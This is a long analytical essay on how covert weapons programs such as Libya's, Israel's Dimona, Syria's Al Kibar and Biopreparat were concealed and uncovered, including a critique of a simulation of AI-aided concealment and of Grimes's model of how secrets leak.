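The nuclear entries in the table come from two IAEA reports, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008). The American and British teams examined the missiles and chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, had inventoried the declared stocks by 19 March 2004.

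| Item | What Libya had | Whether Western services knew |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 preassembled machines and parts for 200 more | Probably, because their estimates of Libya's nuclear equipment were accurate |
| P-2 centrifuges | Two samples, and a large number of parts from an order for 10,000 | Yes, from watching Khan's network |
| Uranium hexafluoride gas | About 2 tonnes bought through Khan's network | Unclear |
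| Yellowcake | 2,263 tonnes, imported from 1978 to 1981 | At least partly, because Libya had reported the later shipments to the IAEA |
| Warhead documents | Information on designing and making a bomb | Unclear, but the disclosure surprised the visiting team |
| Mustard agent | About 25 tonnes | Yes, but American intelligence had estimated 100 tonnes |
| Chemical bombs | 3,563 empty casings | Not the largest store |
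| Scud C missiles | Missiles, launchers and guidance sets | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No program found | They had suspected one |

Western intelligence services were most accurate about Libya's nuclear purchases, because they were watching the supplier. Their chemical estimates were less accurate. CIA director George Tenet told Congress in February 2003 that Libya clearly intended to re-establish its chemical weapons capability, according to the Arms Control Association. Libya had continued some research, but it had made its mustard agent more than a decade earlier and had put the production equipment into storage.

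The inventory of bomb casings grew as the Libyans became more willing to talk. In October 2003 the Libyans told the team that they had 1,500. The following February they took experts to a site outside Tripoli known as the "turkey farm", which held more than 2,800 and had been unknown to Western intelligence. Later they disclosed another 742 in a garage belonging to the head of the weapons programs. When asked about the earlier figure, they said that in October they had not believed Gaddafi would go through with disarmament.

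### How close Libya was to enriching uranium

Libya was probably years away from a working enrichment plant. It told the IAEA that it had successfully tested a single P-1 centrifuge by October 2000. It then started to install three cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges that enrich the gas in stages, with 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Lewis told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans could not even get the centrifuges they had bought to work. If Libya's account of the test is correct, that slightly overstates the failure, but one working centrifuge is of no practical use for making a bomb.

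The P-2 order was far more ambitious, but the parts that arrived included no rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges. Rotors are among the hardest parts to make, and Khan's supplier in South Africa had already tried and failed. Libya had bought a precision machine workshop and had 38 tons of maraging steel. It also had flow-forming machines, which can shape metal into thin-walled tubes. It may have planned to make the rotors itself, but there is no sign that it succeeded.

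Libya was also short of gas to enrich. Uranium hexafluoride is about two thirds uranium by weight, and 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Even if all of Libya's 2 tonnes had been natural uranium, the gas would have contained less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235:

2,000 kg × 0.676 × 0.0071 ≈ 9.6 kg

That is less than the roughly 15 kilograms needed for one bomb, even before losses during processing. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas, enough for several bombs, but received only 2. Its yellowcake contained far more uranium, enough for hundreds of bombs, but Libya could not turn it into gas. The conversion plant it had bought in 1986 was designed to make other uranium compounds and had never operated.

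Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on Libyan equipment, which could have meant that Libya was hiding successful enrichment. Libya said the uranium was already on the equipment when it was imported. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

The IAEA also found no sign that anyone had worked on the warhead documents, and concluded that Libya could not design or make the components of a nuclear weapon. American intelligence had accurately assessed what equipment Libya owned but was less accurate about what Libya could do with it. Shipping records and intercepted calls can show that a country has bought thousands of centrifuge parts, but they give little indication of whether its engineers can assemble them.

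### Why Gaddafi gave up the weapons

Some analysts think Gaddafi gave up the weapons mainly to escape economic and diplomatic isolation. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues that he had decided he needed Western contracts and markets more than weapons. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people, and the United States had its own sanctions. In the late 1990s, years before the Iraq war, Libya approached the Clinton administration to try to end its isolation. Salama's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* also stresses the years of isolation before the decision.

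But Libya was buying nuclear equipment throughout this period. It went back to Khan's network in 1995, when UN sanctions were in force, and placed its largest order in 2000, after the UN had suspended them. Gaddafi may have hoped to settle the Lockerbie case and keep the weapons program. He had some reason to, since the Clinton administration had made cooperation on Lockerbie its condition for better relations. Sanctions explain why he wanted a deal, but not why he offered his weapons in March 2003.

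Officials in the Bush administration gave more credit to the threat of force. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, attributed the decision to Bush's warnings about the danger of having both illicit weapons and ties to terrorism, according to The Washington Times. The timing supports his view, because Libya first contacted MI6 just before the invasion of Iraq. Gaddafi's interest also seemed to fade later in 2003, when American forces were meeting serious resistance in Iraq.

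Fear of invasion explains the rest of the year less well. At meetings in April and May, when American troops had just taken Baghdad, Libya's negotiators made demands and avoided verification. If fear had been decisive, Libya should have been most willing to make concessions then. Joseph sensed that the capture of Saddam Hussein on 13 December weighed on the Libyans in London. The capture may have helped him get a clearer public statement, but it cannot explain the private disclosures, because the second technical visit had ended the day before.

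The seizure of the BBC China's cargo cannot explain the first approach either, as it came more than six months later. In September, before the seizure, Gaddafi had also accepted the idea of visits. But the Libyans had not agreed to any dates, and they admitted a team within two weeks of being told about the seizure. The seizure showed them that Western services knew about purchases they had not disclosed. Tobey also reports that Saif al-Islam later said the discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that the Americans were not trying to humiliate him.

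Tobey was writing in a CIA journal and relied heavily on Tenet's memoir, so he may give intelligence too much credit. But the sequence of events supports his account of how Libya came to disclose so much. The Libyans were still not fully open after the seizure, and they made their largest admissions after Western officers had shown them evidence in October and again in November.

The most plausible account is that isolation made Gaddafi want a settlement, the approaching war made him include his weapons in it, and the evidence from Khan's network persuaded him that he could not keep part of the nuclear program. It probably also helped that the program had achieved so little in 20 years. He was giving up crates of parts, so he had much less to lose than a government with a working bomb would.

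### What Libya left out

After Gaddafi's announcement, Libyan officials cooperated well. Donald Mahley, who led the removal work, wrote that his teams got the access they asked for in the great majority of cases, usually quickly. But in 2005 the presidential WMD Commission warned that important questions about Libya's programs remained, according to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*.

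After Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011, Libya's interim government announced that it had found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent. The bombs Libya had declared were all empty, so the undeclared munitions were the ones closest to ready for use. The American and British teams had missed them. Tobey considers this deliberate cheating by Gaddafi. That seems likely, since a government that had searched its bases for empty casings would probably have known about filled ones.

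Libya's nuclear equipment did leave the country, so the disarmament was not a sham, but the discovery shows that even a cooperative disclosure can be incomplete. The teams had broad access, but as with undeclared sites in Iraq, they needed a reason to visit a particular place, and neither their intelligence services nor the Libyans had mentioned this store.

Libya had also left gaps in its nuclear history. In December 2003 it gave the IAEA a four-page timeline that dated its decision to pursue centrifuge enrichment to 1995. In early 2007, members of Khan's network told the agency about earlier contacts. Libya then acknowledged that Khan had offered to sell it centrifuge technology in January 1984, and that it had turned him down because it lacked the resources. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* points out that this was about a decade earlier than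 Libya had previously admitted. Khan was therefore trying to export the technology three years before the first known sale to Iran.

The designs from 1986 were missing from the timeline too. The IAEA learned of them from former employees of the company that had arranged the deal, and Libya let inspectors see them in December 2006. They were on microfiche in two boxes, whose numbering suggested there had once been others. Libya said it had received nothing else. It also said it had lost many of its records because of reorganizations, so poor record-keeping may explain some of these omissions.

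The agency's wording reflects how much it could check. It called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings when all the available information supported the statement, and "not inconsistent" when there was too little information to confirm the statement but nothing credible against it. The agency used "not inconsistent", the weaker phrase, for its overall conclusion about Libya's nuclear program.

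Several governments saw Gaddafi's fall as a warning against disarming. NATO aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew and killed him in 2011. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the 2003 agreement had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. They assumed that Libya would otherwise have had a usable bomb by 2011, which is doubtful given how little it had achieved by 2003. NATO intervened even though Gaddafi still had much of his mustard agent.

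## What gave the programs away

Libya's government described its own nuclear program, but only after Western officers showed it evidence from Khan's network. The other programs also came to light through a mix of sources: defectors, penetration by spy services, the programs' physical footprint, purchases, accidents, inspections and disclosure by the owners themselves. The source that first raised suspicion was seldom the one that confirmed the program.

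Iraq in 2003 was a false alarm, so the decisive evidence listed for it in the table is what showed that there was no program.

| Case | First tip | Decisive evidence | What that evidence could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Pasechnik's account after he defected, 1989 | The Defense Ministry's share of the work, and how it meant to use the weapons |
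| F-117 | Press reports of stealth work, by 1979 | The Pentagon's announcement, 1988 | How visible the aircraft was on radar |
| Iraq, nuclear | Probably uranium particles on hostages' clothing, winter of 1990–91 | An engineer's account, photographs of calutron magnets and seized papers, 1991 | How soon Iraq could have had a bomb |
| Iraq, biological | Iraq's admission of military research, 1991 | Imported growth media that Iraq could not account for, 1994–95 | Whether Iraq had put germs into weapons |
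| Iraq, 2003 | Curveball's reports, from 2000 | The Iraq Survey Group's search, 2003–04 | That not a single old weapon was left |
| Khan's exports | Reports of sales to Iran, 1989 | Surveillance and informants, from 2000 | Who else had copies of the designs |
| Libya, nuclear | Surveillance of Khan's network, 2000 | Libya's own disclosures, from December 2003 | Whether Libya had left anything out |

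### Existence, purpose and extent

Accidents and physical traces mostly reveal that something exists. Neither the deaths at Sverdlovsk nor the satellite pictures of Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya established what the site was for. A government cannot fully prevent either kind of exposure, because neither requires an insider to talk. An accident also exposes only the part of a program where it happens, which in the Soviet case was a military institute and not Biopreparat.

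Most of the evidence about a program's purpose came from insiders and their papers. Pasechnik, the Iraqi engineer and the Soviet Union's spies at Los Alamos could all say what the buildings were for. But a spy's evidence is hard to show to anyone else, as the CIA and MI6 found with Khan.

Insiders can also invent a program, as Curveball did. The Iraqi engineer was more useful than Curveball because outsiders could check his account against photographs of Tarmiya and then against the magnets.

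Purchases can reveal a program's purpose if the quantities don't fit any innocent use, as with Iraq's growth media. They are good evidence of how much equipment a country owns, but poor evidence of what its engineers can do with it, as in Libya.

The best sources on the extent of covert weapons programs are inspectors and the governments that run them, because both can enter the buildings and count what is inside. Inspectors need the right to go anywhere, which they lacked in Iraq before 1991. Governments know the most about their own programs but choose what to reveal, as the Pentagon did with the F-117 and Libya did with its chemical bombs.

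### Whether people expose programs and satellites only confirm them

The decisive evidence against Biopreparat, Iraq's nuclear program and Khan came largely from insiders, which supports the first half of this claim. The first tips support it much less, because at most three of the seven came from an insider or an intercepted conversation, and one of those three was Curveball's.

Satellites provided leads as well as confirmation. In 1991 they tracked the calutron magnets from one hiding place to the next, and without that the inspectors would not have known where to go. Seven cases are too few to settle the question, but four other nuclear programs provide a further check.

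### Israel's reactor at Dimona

Israel kept its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, secret mainly from the United States, which might have pressed France to stop helping build it. In *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, Cohen and Burr (2015) date the French agreement to October 1957 and the start of large-scale excavation to 1958 or earlier.

American U-2 spy planes may have found Israel's reactor site almost at once. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled that analysts judged it a "probable" nuclear site in 1958 and that their director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react. This account depends on Brugioni's memory. The earliest available American document to mention the reactor records a conversation in late July 1960. An employee of the company that had installed a small American research reactor in Israel told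 embassy officials that the French were building a much larger one near Beersheba, which he had heard about from an Israeli oil executive.

In September 1960, someone on a helicopter carrying the American ambassador asked about an Israeli construction site. Addy Cohen, an Israeli official on the flight, made up an answer, saying it was a textile plant. Military attachés photographed a reactor dome there. In November, Israel hosted Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, who learned during his visit that one institute expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. On 8 December, US intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the site. Newspapers reported the story within days, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes.

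An internal review found that the agencies could have worked this out at least a year earlier. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor, which analysts assumed was the small American one. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. The memorandum about this did not reach senior officials until December 1960. Misfiled papers and poor follow-up are enough to explain the delay, though Cohen and Burr also mention darker explanations, such as sympathetic officials suppressing reports.

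The photographs could not show whether Dimona had a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, which it would need to supply a bomb. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about this on 19 December, and it remained in doubt for years. In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had such a plant or was about to finish one, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. The public got good evidence only in October 1986, when the London *Sunday Times* published photographs that Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, had taken inside an underground plutonium plant. Experts estimated from his figures that Israel had material for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel still neither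 confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

### South Africa's test shafts

The first public tip about South Africa's program came from a Soviet satellite, which revealed both the existence and the purpose of a site in the Kalahari Desert. The satellite photographed the site, Vastrap, where South Africa had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to warn President Carter and the British prime minister. American photographs showed a testing tower and other structures within days, according to the newspaper report *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. The Americans may already have had similar pictures without acting on them.

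Few civilian projects need two deep shafts and a tower in an empty desert. The same kind of camera was much less useful at a factory like Tarmiya, which could have made many things.

South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure, and after that outsiders learned little. About eight months later, the American intelligence memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* stated that the agencies were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to." Analysts had thought a nuclear test was imminent, but South African officials later said that in 1977 they did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb and had planned a trial without the nuclear core. The satellite images correctly indicated the site's purpose but probably made the program look more advanced than it was.

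South Africa kept denying that it had a weapons program. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) described declassified CIA documents that contradicted the denials and stated that South Africa had almost certainly tested a small bomb off its coast in September 1979. A satellite detected a flash on the day of the alleged test, but who caused it is still disputed. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked the plants and production records. As in Libya, outsiders learned the program's extent from a government that had already given it up.

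### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

The reactor Syria built near the Euphrates is the best evidence for the claim about people and satellites. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials explained how they had identified it. By 2001 they had noticed North Korean nuclear specialists dealing with senior Syrians. They judged in 2003 that the work was probably nuclear, and in 2005 they received indications of a project in the eastern region of Dayr az Zawr. A search of satellite images turned up a large, unexplained building only after that.

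The building's exterior hid its purpose. It had no obvious cooling system, heavy power supply or large vents. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid a shape much like North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts checked older images, but the only good one was taken after the exterior was finished.

In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, some during construction. They showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel topped by tubes for control rods and fuel, arranged in a pattern that resembled the one at Yongbyon. To guard against a hoax, analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs with those in the satellite images. The officials refused to say how they got the pictures. Later press accounts said that Israeli agents had copied them from a Syrian official's computer,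 which would make this a case of penetration.

Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria blew up the remains that October, and the demolition exposed heavy concrete structures in the places where the photographs had shown them. The US government said nothing publicly until April 2008, partly because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate.

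The photographs proved that there was a reactor but not that there was a weapons program. The officials had high confidence that the reactor existed but low confidence that the program did, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and could not say where the fuel would come from. They still believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said only that there was "good reason to believe" that its purpose was not peaceful. The officials separated evidence from inference much more carefully than the agencies had over Iraq.

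The Washington Times (2008) reported that President Bashar al-Assad called the building at Al Kibar an unused military site and asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns and in view of satellites. His argument was weak because Tarmiya had no air defenses either, and their absence had helped to hide its purpose. The IAEA found traces of processed uranium at Al Kibar in 2008 and concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

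### Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, analysts at a private institute used commercial satellite images to identify Natanz as a probable centrifuge plant, and the head of the IAEA saw centrifuges there in February 2003. American officials have said they already knew about the site before the exiles' announcement. It is disputed whether the exiles had their own sources or were passing on information from an intelligence service, so it is unclear how governments first learned of Natanz.

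Iran disclosed Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, in a short letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been following the project for years. Iran had apparently learned that they knew about the plant and wanted to declare it before they exposed it, much as Iraq had handed over documents after Hussein Kamel defected.

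Western governments argued that the size of Iran's Fordow plant showed that it was meant for weapons. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. Iran said it wanted a backup in case someone bombed its Natanz plant, which would also explain why it built Fordow inside a mountain. Inspectors could not find out what Iran had intended to do with it.

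The claim about people and satellites holds for Al Kibar, partly holds for Dimona and fails for South Africa. Governments have published too little about how they found the Iranian plants to test the claim there. It would be more accurate to say that analysts can find a building in photographs without an insider's help but often need an insider to explain what it is for, unless it is something like a test shaft, which has hardly any other use.

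### Commercial satellites and automated analysis

In 1960 only governments could photograph a foreign country from above. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), commercial satellites now provide detailed images every day, and some newer ones carry infrared sensors that can detect heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant. Regular coverage should make construction much harder to hide. If analysts had had weekly images of Al Kibar from 2002, they might well have seen the bare reactor hall before Syria covered it.

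A site's owner can try to hide construction from frequent overhead images by building under a roof from the start, or underground, as at Fordow. The images also don't help much when a legal laboratory and an illegal one look alike, as with the renovated Russian institute at Sergiyev Posad.

Automated analysis may change the search for purchases more. In a two-year pilot, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, two American nonprofits, used machine learning to look for suspicious nuclear trade in public records. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that the software picked out 50 new leads from more than four million records. The US government later put at least ten of the entities identified during the project on an export control list, so some of the leads were good. But NTI was judging its own project, and its summary does not give the number of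 false leads. Khan's brokers left this sort of trail across several countries. Software might have connected their orders sooner, but someone would still have had to find out what the parts were for.

The old division therefore seems to survive in a weaker form. Outsiders, including private groups without a government's help, can now find a suspicious building or shipment much more easily, but establishing its purpose has not become easier to the same degree. More data also turns up more innocent activity that looks suspicious. American analysts, for example, mistook an increase in satellite coverage of Iraq for an increase in truck traffic.

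### A simulated race between concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog expect artificial intelligence to help states hide nuclear programs as well as detect them. It could replace some of the specialists a program would otherwise need to recruit, and 3D printing could let a state make centrifuge parts instead of buying them abroad. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that states may struggle to absorb such tools, as they have with earlier nuclear technology. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already use it.

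Their model gives concealment and detection a score each. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, reflecting their view that detection is currently well ahead. The concealment lead is the first score minus the second, so it starts at −30. The chance of detecting a secret program is:

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × lead))

Because of the 0.10, the chance of detection never falls below 10 percent. With these numbers, detection is almost certain at the start. The chance falls from 89 percent when concealment is five points behind to 21 percent when it is five points ahead, so the results depend heavily on when one score overtakes the other.

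Commercial technology improves concealment smoothly in the model, along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120:

concealment after t years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g takes three values, which correspond to initial doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months. Detection improves in jumps because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis. It normally gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot" program, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and the detectors become more sensitive to the gap between the concealment and detection scores. States attempt a secret program at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once every 20 years. In one version of the model, that rate can rise up to fourfold, with most of the increase coming after concealment leads detection by more than about 40 points.

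The table gives the simulated chance of at least one undetected program within ten years.

| Initial doubling time of concealment | Normal upgrades | Moonshot | Normal upgrades, rising attempts | Moonshot, rising attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that large, early investments in detection work well against moderate growth but not against the fastest. In their equations for the fastest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about 1.1 years with normal upgrades and about 1.4 years with a large, early investment, a delay of about four months. For that scenario, they recommend controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

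The near-zero risk in the slowest scenario is less reassuring than it looks, because after ten years of the moonshot, detection leads concealment by only about two points and would fall behind about four months later. Concealment can reach 120 but detection stops at 82, so concealment overtakes detection in every scenario if the simulation runs long enough without more upgrades.

These are simulations, and the paper describes the model as a way to organize thinking, not a forecast. Its growth rates come from 3D printing, computer chips and AI systems, none of which measures how well a state can hide an enrichment plant. The detection curve is based on the IAEA's goal of a 90 percent chance of detecting when a state diverts a significant amount of nuclear material. Inspectors in Iraq were good at detecting diversion but missed the undeclared plants, so the model may give detection too large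 a starting advantage. The paper checks its rate of attempts against four secret programs uncovered since 1991, a count that leaves out Libya's program and, necessarily, any that remain undiscovered.

The article also misstates one result. It says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its own formula gives a reduction of about 6 percent. The error matters for policy because the article recommends raising this minimum as one of the most effective measures.

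The model also bases detection on technology and does not account separately for defectors or informants. A state that replaced some of its engineers with AI would have fewer people who could tell outsiders what its buildings were for, and better satellites would only partly make up for that loss.

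## How long concealment lasted, and what can be inferred from it

Allison and Herzog had to assume how quickly outsiders detect secret programs because the historical record supports only a rough estimate. The known cases show how much concealment times vary, but they are weak evidence of how long a typical program stays hidden.

The table gives four dates for each program, with the years since its start in parentheses. A dagger marks a disputed or uncertain date, and "at least" marks an interval that may have been longer. The table omits Iraq in 2003 because it had no program then. It adds a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina built in secret near Pilcaniyeu. The plant's history comes from *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence assessments.

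| Program | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, as seen from Moscow | Summer 1942 | September 1941† (1 year before) | Summer 1943† (1) | August 1945 (3) |
| Dimona reactor | October 1957† | 1958 or July 1960† (1 or 3) | December 1960 (3) | December 1960 (3) |
| Biopreparat | 1971† | 1979–80 (8–9) | October 1989† (18) | April 1992 (21) |
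| Tacit Blue | December 1976 | None known | None known | April 1996 (at least 19) |
| Pilcaniyeu plant | 1978 | 1981† (3) | Unknown | November 1983 (at least 5) |
| F-117 | November 1978 | By 1979† (1 or less) | Unknown | November 1988 (10) |
| Libya, nuclear | Early 1980s† | 2000 (about 17) | 2002† (about 19) | December 2003 (about 20) |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1982 | Winter of 1990–91† (8–9) | July 1991 (9) | July 1991 (9) |
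| Iraq, biological | By the end of 1986† | 1991† (at least 4) | July 1995 (at least 8) | July 1995 (at least 8) |
| Khan's exports | 1987 | 1989† (2) | April 2000 (13) | February 2004 (17) |
| Bird of Prey | 1992 | None known | None known | 2002 (at least 10) |
| Al Kibar reactor | By 2001† | 2001–03† (unclear) | Spring 2007 (at least 6) | April 2008 (at least 7) |

### Why the intervals differ so much

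Rivals suspected some programs almost at once and others only after 8 to 17 years. Whether a rival already had a source in the right place mattered more than a program's size. Khan's network had more than 50 key people and attracted suspicion in about two years, while Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff and avoided it for eight or nine years. The Soviet Union had a source in the British government before the American atomic bomb project was organized, but nobody was looking for calutrons in Iraq.

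The time from suspicion to confirmation ranges from a few months to 11 years. Confirmation came quickly in Iraq in 1991, when inspectors could enter buildings and follow trucks. It took longer for Biopreparat, because Moscow had a plausible story and kept foreigners out, and for Khan, because few officials followed up the early reports.

Governments largely controlled how much longer the public had to wait to learn of a program. They sometimes kept quiet to protect a source, and sometimes because they saw little they could do. The CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* cites North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan as cases where policymakers concluded they had no strong way to block a program once it was fully under way.

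Some of the variation comes from the choice of dates. Libya initially told inspectors that its decision to pursue centrifuges dated from 1995. Counting from that year shortens the time to first suspicion from about 17 years to 5. The reactor at Dimona became public after about three years, but good public evidence of the weapons work there took 29 years to emerge.

The dates of first suspicion are also provisional. American assessments of Argentina from the early 1980s do not mention the Pilcaniyeu plant, but the CIA claimed in a November 1985 paper that it had known about the plant since 1981. According to a former Argentine official, an American embassy attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and the Argentines camouflaged everything and staged a false visit. The Americans may have found the building without learning what it was for. The 1981 date is wrong if they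 learned nothing until Argentina's president announced the plant in 1983.

### Programs missing from the table

A table of known programs leaves out those that nobody has found. Suppose ten programs began in the same year, and outsiders found five of them after 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, while the other five are still secret after 30. A historian who knows only about the first five would report an average concealment of 8 years, although half of the ten have stayed secret for more than 30.

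Research on known cases cannot show how often big secrets stay hidden, because nobody can count the secrets still being kept. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes this point in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), arguing against the common belief that big secrets always come out.

A program that began in 2016 can appear in a table made in 2026 only if it was exposed within ten years. Recent programs therefore appear to have been hidden only briefly, even if governments have become no better at finding them.

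Other omissions may bias the result the opposite way. An intelligence service that finds a program in its first year may keep that success classified, particularly if private pressure stops the program. The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, argues that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose mistaken assessments but not the services' ordinary competence. The table may therefore include too many long-lived programs among those governments found, and none of those they never found.

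### Programs revealed by choice

Tacit Blue and Bird of Prey stayed secret until their owners revealed them, so their concealment times are only minimums for how long they could have stayed hidden. Statisticians call such observations *censored*. Survival times in a medical trial are censored in the same way when the trial ends while some patients are still alive.

Suppose outsiders find one program after 6 years and another after 12, while the owner of a third announces it after 9. The average of the three figures is 9 years, but this treats the announcement as a discovery. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, a better estimate divides all the years of secrecy by the number of discoveries:

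(6 + 12 + 9) / 2 = 13.5 years

The third program adds nine years of successful hiding but no discovery, so it raises the estimate.

Tacit Blue and Bird of Prey stayed secret for a combined total of about 29 years. Neither is known to have been discovered in that time, so an average time to discovery can't be calculated. If outsiders had had a 10 percent chance of discovering each aircraft every year, the chance of both staying hidden would have been only about 5 percent, so the yearly chance was probably lower. But these aircraft are well-known examples because their secrecy held, so they are weak evidence of the odds for other secret aircraft.

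Argentina's five years are also a minimum, at least for public exposure, as are the ten years for which the F-117's shape stayed hidden.

### A model of how secrets leak

Since the cases cannot supply a reliable average, some researchers start from the number of people who could talk. The best-known attempt is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings. His model assumes that each insider has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak is enough. With *N* insiders, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

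1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

φ is the chance that at least one insider leaks in a given year, and the formula uses it as a yearly rate of leaks.

The original paper also applied this formula to a group that shrinks as its members die. The calculated chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published about five weeks later, replaced φt with the sum of the changing yearly rates. The results for a constant number of insiders did not change.

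The correction did not fix another problem, which is that the model allows at most one expected leak per unit of time, whatever the unit, because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The 2016 paper counts in years and finds that a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) counts in weeks, and at its weekly rate the chance of exposure for the same number of people would reach 95 percent in about 56 weeks.

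A simpler version avoids this by multiplying the number of people by the yearly rate:

chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−Npt)

Grimes's lowest estimate of *p* is about 4 in a million per person per year. For 30,000 insiders over 15 years:

Npt = 30,000 × 0.000004 × 15 = 1.8, and 1 − e^(−1.8) ≈ 0.83

The chance of a leak is about 83 percent, or 82 percent with the original formula. With 300 insiders, it is about 1.8 percent. Grimes calculated that a secret can have at most 838 insiders to keep the chance of a leak over 15 years at or below 5 percent.

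The larger example is close in size to Biopreparat, which had 25,000 to 32,000 people and ran for about 16 years from 1973 before Pasechnik defected. Under the model, the chance of a leak by then is 85 percent, so his defection fits reasonably well. A defection ten years earlier would also have fitted, since the chance of a leak within six years is about half. One defection therefore cannot show that the model's rate is right.

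### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed American scandals. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after penicillin became a known cure. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI about six years after his first complaints. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated a minimum value of *p* from that assumption.

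"On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs" takes its lowest leak rate per person per year from PRISM, the program Edward Snowden exposed, and counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 as insiders. The estimate for Biopreparat therefore does little more than extend the PRISM case from 6 years to 16. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times higher, which raises the chance that at least one of 300 insiders leaks within 15 years from 1.8 percent to about 67 percent.

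Hagen objects that three exposed secrets are a biased sample, since secrets that never came out would have given lower rates. Grimes acknowledges this might be so but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. His use of total staff numbers does lower *p*, because few of the agency's employees can have known about PRISM.

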